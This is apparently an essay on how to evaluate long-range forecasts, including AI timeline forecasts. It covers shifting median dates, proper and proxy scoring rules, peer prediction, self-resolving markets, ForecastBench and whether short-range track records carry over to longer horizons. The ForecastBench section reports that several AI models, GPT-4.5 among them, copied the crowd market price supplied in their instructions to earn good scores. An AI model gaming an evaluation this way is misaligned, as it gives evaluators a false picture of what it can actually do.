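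In the snapshot of the Metaculus question described earlier, forecasters had put 25% of their probability before 10 October 2026 and had a median of April 2030. The passing of that date alone should have moved the median to the date by which they had originally put 62.5% of their probability, which was probably around 2033. But the median was still April 2030 in late 2026, so either other news had made forecasters expect faster progress or the people who joined later were more optimistic.

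Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median date for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It was still 2027 in January 2025 but had moved to December 2030 a year later. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI then moved about a year and a half earlier in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

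The passing of one year wouldn't usually explain a shift of more than three years during 2025, so Kokotajlo must have changed his mind about the pace of progress. If he had good reasons, it isn't evidence of bad reasoning. Some newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the year he had once thought *most likely* with his new median. These can be far apart, because if an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year, the most likely year is always the next one, even if the median is 15 years away.

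We also can't apply the movement test to a series of median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that even for expected values, any sequence could be likely for a rational forecaster, unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was at each point. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, a date can move by decades. Forecasters who want others to be able to check their revisions should therefore record, at each update, their probability that the event will happen by a fixed deadline, such as the start of 2035.

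A median date that keeps moving later counts against a forecaster who had put a lot of probability on the years that passed. If a forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance and has said for ten years that the median time to an event is two years, they initially gave only a 3% chance that ten years would pass without it. With the same assumption, a forecaster whose median was always 15 years gave that a 63% chance.

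### When a crowd must be overconfident

A group's forecasts can sometimes show that many of its members will be wrong. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities such as the value of the leading AI companies, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) analysed the replies in February 2025, before they could be scored.

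One question was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini noticed that at most half of the readers could be right, whatever the result. Many had given narrow ranges that didn't overlap, although anyone could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right.

The reasoning works for any question of this kind. The people who are right are those whose ranges contain the answer, so the largest share of people who can be right is the largest share of ranges that have a value in common. If no value lies in at least 90% of the ranges, fewer than 90% of the people will be right whatever happens.

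On a single question this could be bad luck. People who know different things may be right 90% of the time overall and still disagree badly on one question. But if it happens on every question, their average success rate must be below 90%, so as a group they are overconfident. Carlini reports overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI would never be useful, although the ranges on some questions were fairly wide.

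The check doesn't identify which readers were overconfident. The half whose ranges contain the answer might be perfectly calibrated. It also can't detect overconfidence that everyone shares. If all the readers had given the same narrow range, they would have passed even if the answer fell outside it.

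## Can other forecasts stand in for the missing outcome?

Before an outcome is known, an evaluator can often see other people's forecasts of it. If many good forecasters give a milestone a 30% chance, we could score each forecast today by how far it is from 30%. The 30% is then a proxy, a quantity available now that is used in place of the missing outcome.

### Scoring against a proxy

Whether this ranks forecasters correctly depends on the proxy's average error, as Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues show in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017). Suppose an event has a true probability q, a forecaster reports p, and the proxy is x. The proxy might come out too high or too low, so we treat it as random, with an average of m. Then

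expected (p − x)² = (p − m)² + variance of x

The variance is the same for every forecaster, so only the first term affects the ranking. If the proxy is unbiased (m = q), the best report is the true probability, and forecasters rank by their distance from it, as they do under the Brier score. The outcome is itself an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

An unbiased proxy can even be better than the outcome for ranking forecasters, because it can be less noisy. In the earlier example, it took about 170 questions with known outcomes to be 95% sure of ranking a forecaster who correctly says 80% above one who says 90%. With a proxy that is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, it takes about 11 questions.

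If the proxy is instead too high by b on average, the report with the best expected score is also too high by b. In the same example, a bias of 5 percentage points would make the two forecasters tie. With a larger bias, the worse forecaster would win, and adding questions would make that more certain.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of geopolitical events for US intelligence agencies. As a proxy for each outcome, they used the forecasters' average from the question's first week, shifted further from 50%, so that an average of 70%, for example, became 84%.

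They illustrate why this adjustment is needed with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, both equally likely. Two forecasters each toss it once in private. Someone who sees heads should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads. If both see heads and say 68%, the right forecast is 76%, because the coin has landed heads twice and each forecaster knows about only one toss.

The test used 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, Witkowski and colleagues used the outcomes of 30 questions to decide who was better, then checked whether the same person scored better on 30 other questions. This happened 71% of the time with scores based on outcomes and 65% of the time with proxy scores. Because 30 outcomes are an unreliable guide to who is really better, the researchers also estimated how often each method identified the better forecaster,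 which was 82% of the time for outcome scores and 73% for proxy scores. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores.

A second comparison is closer to the problem of judging open forecasts. Given two forecasters, proxy scores on 30 questions predicted which one would eventually do better on *those same questions* 71% of the time. Scores on 30 other questions that had already resolved predicted this equally well. However, all these questions were due to close within ten months, so the result doesn't show that a crowd is nearly unbiased about events decades away.

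### Predicting another group's forecast

Forecasters who know they will be scored against a proxy do best by predicting the proxy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) make this the explicit task by dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

Honesty is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. Here that requires each forecaster's best guess of the other group's median to equal their best guess of the truth.

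Even then, it may not be the only equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful modelling, and expects it to give the same answer whoever does it, only the careful answer remains an equilibrium.

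A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased, or who has information that group lacks, should predict the group's answer instead of giving their own. Karger and colleagues' solution is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. This seems reasonable for a fact that anyone would accept once they saw it, but it is less convincing for a disputed argument about AI progress, since the person who finds the argument also has to persuade the rest of the team.

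Karger and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in an earlier US government tournament. The prizes in a third group went to people chosen at random. The table gives each group's median error relative to the average of this third group, in standard deviations, so lower is better:

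| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as people who tried to be right, and both groups were significantly more accurate than people with no reason to try. A second measure scored the whole range each person gave as well as their central estimate, with lower scores being better. On that measure, the matching group (−0.51) did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.61).

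But the panel's own prizes depended on the outcomes, so the experiment shows only that people aim for the truth when they have to match experts who are aiming for it. On a question about 2040, two groups would have only each other to predict, and the experiment didn't test that case. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, where the alternative is often no incentive for accuracy.

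### Rewarding honesty without an outcome

The coin example also shows why simply paying people to agree doesn't work. Someone who sees heads believes the next toss has a 68% chance of landing heads. But another forecaster may have seen tails and said 32%. The first forecaster therefore expects the other's forecast to average 0.68 × 68% + 0.32 × 32%, or about 56%, and should say 56% instead of 68% to match it.

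In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method called peer prediction. The organiser asks each forecaster what they saw, works out what this implies about another forecaster's report, and scores that implied forecast with a proper scoring rule. If you report heads, the organiser enters a 68% forecast that the other person will also report heads. If you report tails, the organiser enters 32%. These are the expected Brier scores for someone who really saw heads:

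| | The other person is honest | The other person always says "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports heads | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Reports tails | 0.35 | 0.46 |

If everyone else is honest, each person does best by being honest too. But if everyone always says "heads", nobody can gain by saying anything else, even the people who saw tails. Everyone also scores better than they would if everyone were honest, although the organiser learns nothing.

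For peer prediction, the organiser has to know the probabilities behind the coin. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require this. It asks each person what they saw and also what share of the group they think saw heads. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average share people predicted for it)

where the average is a geometric mean. People therefore do well if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

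Suppose the group is large and the coin favours heads. About 80% of people report heads. Those who saw heads predict that 68% of the group will report heads, and those who saw tails predict 32%, for a geometric average of 58.5%. The answer "heads" then scores ln(0.80/0.585), or 0.31, and "tails" scores −0.62. If the coin favours tails, the scores swap. Someone who saw heads thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin favours heads, so they expect to score 0.13 by telling the truth and −0.43 by lying. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

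This works because people who saw heads take it as evidence that heads are common, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common heads are. The same reasoning could apply to opinions about whether a milestone will arrive before 2035, if people start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That is a big assumption for AI forecasts. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, disagree after long discussions of much the same evidence.

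### Markets that settle themselves

If someone has to match a group that has pooled many tosses of the coin, they no longer have a reason to hedge. The group will know which way the coin is biased and say 80% or 20%. Someone who saw heads thinks there is an 80% chance the group will say 80% and a 20% chance it will say 20%. The average is 68%, which is what they believe themselves.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this idea:

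1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability.
3. The final forecast takes the place of the outcome. Each forecaster earns money if they moved the previous forecast towards it and loses money if they moved it away.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

Someone who changes the market's forecast from p to p′ earns r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)), where r is the market's final forecast. If they raise the forecast from 50% to 60%, they earn 0.061 if the final forecast is 70% and lose 0.061 if it is 40%.

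The flat fee is there because a forecaster near the end could mislead the final one. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster's evidence supports 49%, but different evidence would have supported 99%. Only one person follows, with almost no information. If the forecaster falsely reports 99%, the next person believes it and reports about 99% too. The forecaster's log penalty against the final forecast is then 0.055, compared with 0.693 for truthfully reporting 49%.

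The temptation disappears if enough well-informed people forecast afterwards. Suppose the market is forecasting which way the coin is biased. By Srinivasan and colleagues' bound, 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the final forecast a person expects within one percentage point of that person's own belief. If the coin's bias were only 55 to 45, the bound would require 461 of them. The later forecasters also need independent evidence. Most people who forecast AI progress read the same benchmark results and many of the same essays, so hundreds of forecasts might contain only a few independent pieces of evidence.

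Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these assumptions. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but forecasters after the first earn nothing from it because none of them improves on the previous forecast. That makes it less attractive than the equivalent equilibrium in peer prediction.

There is little evidence about how such markets work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which later proved to have predicted about 75% of the replications correctly. But the traders had expected payment based on the actual results, so this doesn't show that a market would work if traders knew it would pay according to its own final prices.

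### When everyone is wrong together

Suppose every forecaster has read the same mistaken report and gives a milestone a 10% chance, when the right probability is 40%. One of them then notices the mistake. If an evaluator scores everyone by their squared distance from the group's forecast, this person gets a penalty of 0.09 for saying 40% and none for repeating the error. This scoring method rewards the worse forecast, because the person's expected Brier score on the actual outcome is 0.24 for saying 40% and 0.33 for saying 10%, and lower scores are better.

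Reciprocal scoring has the same problem. A self-resolving market can reward someone for correcting an error only if later forecasters accept the correction. Bayesian truth serum can favour a minority opinion that is more common than people expected, but this doesn't help if almost nobody holds the right opinion.

Karger and colleagues' second study included a shared error of this kind. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams didn't communicate, and their prizes depended on how close they came to each other's medians. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues present as evidence that the method gives stable results.

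The two teams' combined forecasts of deaths without any new policy were much too low:

| | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

A forecaster who correctly expected more than 300,000 deaths in 2021 would probably have earned more by saying 110,000. The actual death count eventually showed that 110,000 was too low, but nobody will observe how many lives all 13 policies would have saved. The teams could have agreed about the policies because they had good judgement, or just because they had read the same epidemiological models.

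In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but that their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average. So dishonesty was probably not the main problem in this study. Honest forecasters can also share an error. For example, people forecasting AI progress could all underestimate its speed.

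### ForecastBench and the crowd's price

In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) originally used the crowd's forecast as a proxy for the outcome of open questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Each night, the benchmark scored every forecast on these questions by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the day before. When a question resolved, the outcome replaced the crowd's forecast and the score became final. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

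For example, suppose the crowd gives an event a 40% chance and a model has good reasons to say 70%. If forecasts are scored by their squared difference from the crowd's, the model has a penalty of 0.09 until the crowd moves, and a model that copies the crowd has none. If 70% is right, the first model has the better expected Brier score at resolution (0.21 against 0.30, where lower is better). But if the question won't resolve until 2035, the copier could stay ahead for years.

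Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that several models were copying the crowd's forecast, a market price included in their instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the benchmark's best model, submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. The organisers wrote that this tactic works but "reveals little about underlying capabilities". They pointed to a separate leaderboard, for models that aren't given the price, as a better measure of what models can do alone.

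The main leaderboard now appears to ignore open questions. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score of 75.6 in August 2026 from their 57 resolved market questions alone. The market price still has a role, as a measure of how hard each question was. The benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, averages the differences, and adds back the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions. It then converts the result to an index:

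index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

Because outcomes determine the final scores, a model can now rank above the market only by being more accurate. But copying the market price is still hard to beat. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because the price in their instructions was ten days older.

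Copying this older price would earn 70.93 points. The superforecasters score 4.67 points more than that, and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scores 5.67 points more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the evidence is more consistent with the two being equally good than with the AI being better. The institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

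The index also changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts and their average advantage over the market stayed the same. The score fell because the formula adds the market's average Brier score to everyone's result, and that average had risen.

### Waiting for a better-informed crowd

An evaluator could also score today's forecasts against a forecast of the same event made a few years later. Suppose two people in 2026 forecast whether a milestone will arrive by 2040. The first says 50% and the second says 20%. In 2030, with the question still open, a crowd puts the probability at 60%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the crowd's forecast, the first person's is 0.01 and the second's is 0.16.

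If 60% is the right probability given what people know in 2030, the difference between these penalties, 0.15, is also the expected difference between the two final Brier scores. The evaluator therefore knows this expected difference ten years before the deadline. The milestone might still not be reached, but that would be because of events nobody could have predicted even in 2030.

This gives forecasters credit for anticipating news. A later crowd has seen four more years of AI progress, so someone who expected that progress in 2026 will be closer to the crowd's new forecast. There is some evidence that crowds absorb news. On 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that the market price's Brier score improved by 9%, from 0.0843 when the organisers chose the questions to 0.0767 ten days later.

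The 2030 crowd's forecast can rank the two people correctly without being exactly right. In the example, it does so as long as the right probability is above 35%, halfway between their forecasts. If one had said 50% and the other 55%, the right probability would have to be above 52.5%. A rough proxy can therefore be good enough to choose between forecasters who disagree a lot, but not between those who nearly agree.

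If the right probability in 2030 is only 30%, scoring the two people against the crowd's 60% will rank them in the wrong order. This could happen if the 2030 crowd still shares an error with the 2026 crowd. The error may not show in how the crowd's forecasts change, since a crowd that is always 30 points too high can still respond to each piece of news by the right amount. A well-known forecaster may also influence the later crowd, and so score better by persuading people than by being right.

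Some errors are more likely than others to disappear by 2030. If people in 2026 misjudge how fast AI will improve at programming over the next four years, the crowd of 2030 will have seen what happened. They may also misjudge how long it takes to automate the rest of the economy once AI can do the work of the best experts. If no such AI exists by 2030, the crowd of 2030 may have little new evidence on that question and could easily make the same mistake.

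## Does a good short-range record carry over to long horizons?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but we could trust the people who were right about 2025 and 2026. Their track record would have to be long enough to show that they were skilled and not just lucky, and the same skill would have to work when the horizon is ten times as long.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. These figures are realistic, since in the earlier example the forecaster who correctly says 80% beats the one who says 90% by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

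An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this lead, using a test that gives a false positive only 5% of the time. The number of independent questions needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1/0.01)² ≈ 785

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. (A confidence sequence, which lets the evaluator check the results as they arrive, usually needs somewhat more.) Smaller leads are much harder to detect:

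| True lead in average Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 197 |
| 0.01 | 785 |
| 0.005 | 3,140 |

Someone who forecasts the news every day could answer 785 questions in a few years, but answering that many ten-year questions at 20 a year would take 39 years, and the last ones would take another ten years to resolve.

Luck is an even bigger problem when an evaluator picks the best of many forecasters. If 100 equally skilled people answer 38 independent questions, the luckiest will typically beat the group's average by about 0.04, which is four times the real lead in the example.

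Most sets of questions aren't independent, either. If the score differences on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the whole set is worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 38 questions provide as much information as about 4.5 independent ones. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five in this case. Questions about AI could easily be this closely related.

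Le (2026) faced the same problem in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet on future events. Many of the trades concerned the same event. Allowing for this made the standard errors on Kalshi about 50 times as large as if the trades had been independent, so roughly 2,500 trades provided as much information as one independent trade.

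### Professionals against bots

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a true lead of about six points for either team. If the professionals really are 0.26 points better, Metaculus would need more than 1,000 times as many questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

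Larger gaps are much easier to detect. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points, and 93 questions were enough to show that this wasn't luck. So the tournaments are good evidence that the bots have nearly caught up, though they can't show which team is now ahead.

They are also tests of short-range forecasting. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the previous tournament, in which the teams competed on 99 questions due to resolve between January and May 2026. A decisive win would have shown which team was better at forecasting a few months ahead.

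### Grading old forecasts

Researchers can study longer horizons without waiting by looking up forecasts made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from the old forecasts.

Precise forecasts, like vague ones, could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave a precise number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that could have been used to check it disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

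The difficulty of the questions is also hard to judge. Predicting that the world's population would keep growing, for example, took little skill. A fair evaluation would compare each forecast with one made by a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, but the old studies seldom make this possible. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the results, so the forecasters may have had little reason to be careful.

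Muehlhauser commissioned a new study that aimed to grade at least 400 long-range forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study graded it as 13 years off because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which seems fairly close, but the study marked the forecast as wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

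These difficulties don't show that long-range forecasts are bad. They mean that we can't use most of the old ones to find out.

### Do the same people stay ahead?

Every forecaster's accuracy could fall as the horizon lengthens without changing who is best. To know whether a track record carries over, we need to follow the same groups of forecasters at short and long range.

In a project called Expert Political Judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts precise questions about politics and economics over horizons of one to 25 years. The experts chose from prepared answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. They answered questions both inside and outside their own field.

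Tetlock published the first results in 2005, when few of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due. Muehlhauser gives the calibration and discrimination scores, which convert roughly to these figures:

| | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside their field, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Inside their field, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
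| Outside their field, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Outside their field, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Experts' accuracy did decline with longer horizons, but Muehlhauser points out that it declined less than Tetlock's later phrase, "declined toward chance five years out", suggests. More interestingly, experts predicted slightly more of the variation inside their own field than outside it at one to two years, but no more at three to five. This is only suggestive evidence that expertise helps less at longer horizons, because the short-range and long-range questions were different and the initial advantage was small.

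Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project had more encouraging results. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at putting their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Superforecasters were still much better than chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly at longer horizons. But most of the project's forecasts were only one to six months ahead, so extending the pattern to ten years is very speculative.

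In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for some of the longest forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances of changes such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or a national border moving within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

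This is the best evidence here that a short-range advantage tells us something about longer horizons. However, it comes from a few topics, which the researchers chose because they change slowly and so give forecasters a reasonable chance. Correlation is a problem here too, because the break-up of the Soviet Union redrew many borders at once. A 1988 forecast about any of those borders was largely a forecast about that one event.

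### Why distant questions can look easier

Analysts sometimes find that long-range forecasts are *more* accurate than short-range ones. This is usually because people ask different questions about the distant future.

Predicting whether Britain will still have a monarch in ten years is much easier than predicting whether a company's share price will rise tomorrow, so a good forecaster can expect a much better Brier score on the first question. Anyone who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that forecasting ten years ahead is easier than forecasting one day ahead.

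niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* separates this effect from the effect of distance. The analysis uses about 48,000 predictions from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and less formal site, made between a day and ten years before the outcome. niplav measured the relation between Brier score and the time to resolution in three ways:

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
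|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | Correlation of 0.02 | Correlation of −0.02 |
| Average score of each question | Correlation of −0.01 | Correlation of −0.05 |
| Forecasts of the same question at different times | Later forecasts generally better | Later forecasts generally better |

A negative correlation means that longer-range forecasts did better. All four correlations are close to zero. Only the within-question comparison shows the expected pattern, because it holds the event fixed and changes only the distance. *Compromising improves forecasting* also found that forecasters became more accurate over roughly the last 100 days before a deadline, though not steadily.

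Even the within-question result partly reflects the passing of time. If a question asks whether something will happen by the end of the year, and it hasn't happened by 30 December, anyone can give an accurate forecast without learning anything else. The Metaculus sample is also much smaller than it looks, because it consists of repeated snapshots of the crowd's forecast on 557 questions.

niplav tried to estimate how far ahead people can see before their forecasts become no better than guessing. For Metaculus, the answer ranged from less than a day to about 5 × 10²⁰ years, depending on which forecasts niplav compared and which curve niplav fitted to them. Nobody should use numbers like these to decide how far to trust a forecast for 2040.

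Charles Dillon also found, in a 2021 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, that longer-range predictions were more accurate. Dillon hoped the study would help forecasters notice common mistakes, and did not intend its results to be used to correct long-term forecasts. That seems right, since a correction based on comparing different questions would make distant forecasts more confident for no good reason.

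### What a million questions can show

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a much larger study in PNAS in 2026. They used about one million resolved questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subject areas and horizons from hours to years. They found the forecasts well calibrated overall. Their preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration "emerges early, when information is scarce".

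Tabarrok (2026) welcomed the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writing "Can't beat that". Decker (2026) was less impressed in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, because good calibration alone requires very little knowledge.

A more basic problem for long-range forecasting is that the platforms are young. Metaculus opened in 2015 and the other three in 2020 or later. Only Metaculus could have contributed a resolved question that had been open for ten years, and none of the four could have contributed one open for 15. So a million questions from these platforms provide almost no evidence about forecasts made in 2026 for 2040.

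Le's data have the same limitation. The Kalshi trades begin in July 2021 and the Polymarket trades in March 2023, and both end in December 2025, so no trade could have come more than four and a half years before its outcome. Le's longest horizon category is "one month and over". Among Kalshi's political trades, the median time to resolution was about 36 days for trades of a single contract and nine days for trades of more than 100.

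Even so, Le found that the meaning of a price depends on both the subject and the horizon. Le measured this by fitting a slope b to the relation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a is zero, a slope of 1 means that prices are well calibrated. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

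| Subject | 12–24 hours ahead | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Suppose a sports contract trades at 70 cents and a is zero. A day before the outcome, the slope implies a probability of about 71%, so it would be reasonable to treat the price as the probability. More than a month before, the same price implies about 81%. A market's good record on the day before games would therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of its prices a month earlier. Perhaps traders don't want to tie up their money for months to correct a slightly wrong price.

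Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in slopes comes from measurement error, after accounting for trades on the same event. But the political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges.

This is compatible with the PNAS study's finding of good overall calibration. On Kalshi, the average gap between market prices and how often events happened, weighted by contracts traded, was 12 percentage points in politics and less than one point in sports. Politics made up only 3% of the markets, so a 12-point error there would add less than half a point to an average across all markets. Similarly, forecasts of AI milestones could be badly calibrated without much changing an average over a million questions.

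Le also built a model to predict the slope from the subject, the horizon and the size of the trade. The model worked well when Le left out one combination of these at a time, explaining about 72% of the variation, but poorly when Le left out a whole subject. We should therefore be reluctant to estimate the calibration of ten-year AI forecasts from forecasts about football and elections.

Climate forecasters face the same choice between relevance and sample size. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes markets that came close to the actual values, but there were only six independent forecasts, and none extended more than seven months ahead. Running many shorter markets would produce enough data for a proper statistical test, but would make it even less clear whether the results applied to forecasts several years ahead.

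### What has to stay the same

A short-range record should involve questions similar to those in the long-range forecast it is used to judge. Even at short range, there is dispute over whether a record on one set of questions carries over to another. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports databases and climate records. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is much less data. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

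Muehlhauser had similar doubts about applying Tetlock's results to Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Tetlock had chosen questions with clear answers and usable base rates. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their questions quickly while preparing grants, and some were about events that had never happened. But the staff had practised calibration and knew Tetlock's results, which the experts in his study could not have known.

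For a good short-range record to carry over, the process behind the events also has to be reasonably stable, or the forecaster has to understand how it will change. A record of one or two years may not distinguish between theories that imply very different forecasts for the next ten. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI capability to double every year, and another expects one doubling in the first year, 1.1 in the second, 1.21 in the third, and so on. Their forecasts are identical after one year and differ by only 7% after two, but by a factor of 61 after ten.

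Finally, the errors need to have the same causes at both horizons. Suppose a forecaster predicts a quantity a month ahead. The quantity fluctuates randomly by about one point a month, and the forecaster also has the trend wrong by 0.1 points a month. The trend error accounts for only about 1% of the expected squared error, so the monthly forecasts could look excellent.

Over ten years, the random fluctuations partly cancel out and leave a typical error of 11 points. The mistake about the trend adds up in full to 12 points, so it accounts for more than half of the expected squared error. An evaluator with only the monthly forecasts would need about 785 of them, or 65 years' worth, for an 80% chance of noticing the mistake.

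A good short-range record on AI milestones may not carry over to long-range forecasts. Erdil's prediction that AIs will soon be able to beat any video game on Steam tests a view of how quickly AI is improving. A forecast of full automation may also depend on how quickly companies build robots and reorganise their work, which the Steam prediction doesn't test.

### Habits and knowledge

A good short-range record may carry over to long horizons because many of the habits behind it don't depend on the horizon. Good forecasters tend to start from base rates, consider how they could be wrong, and avoid saying 95% when they mean 75%. Someone who is badly overconfident about next year will probably be overconfident about 2040 too. The superforecasters' accuracy a year ahead fits this view, as does the 2023 result that accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise hadn't helped at short range.

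The case against carryover is that short-range forecasters also rely on knowledge that goes out of date. Careful reading of the latest polls can help a forecaster a lot on a three-month question about an election, but those polls will be almost worthless for predicting the election after next. niplav suggests that some systems move slowly enough to be predictable over a few years but are nearly random over decades, because small disturbances have time to grow. If so, even a forecaster with perfect habits couldn't predict much about the distant outcome.

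Both arguments could be right about different parts of accuracy. In Tetlock's 2005 results, experts forecasting in their own field were about as well calibrated at longer horizons as at short ones, but they were somewhat worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster with good habits who knew less about the distant future could stay calibrated by moving their probabilities towards the base rate.

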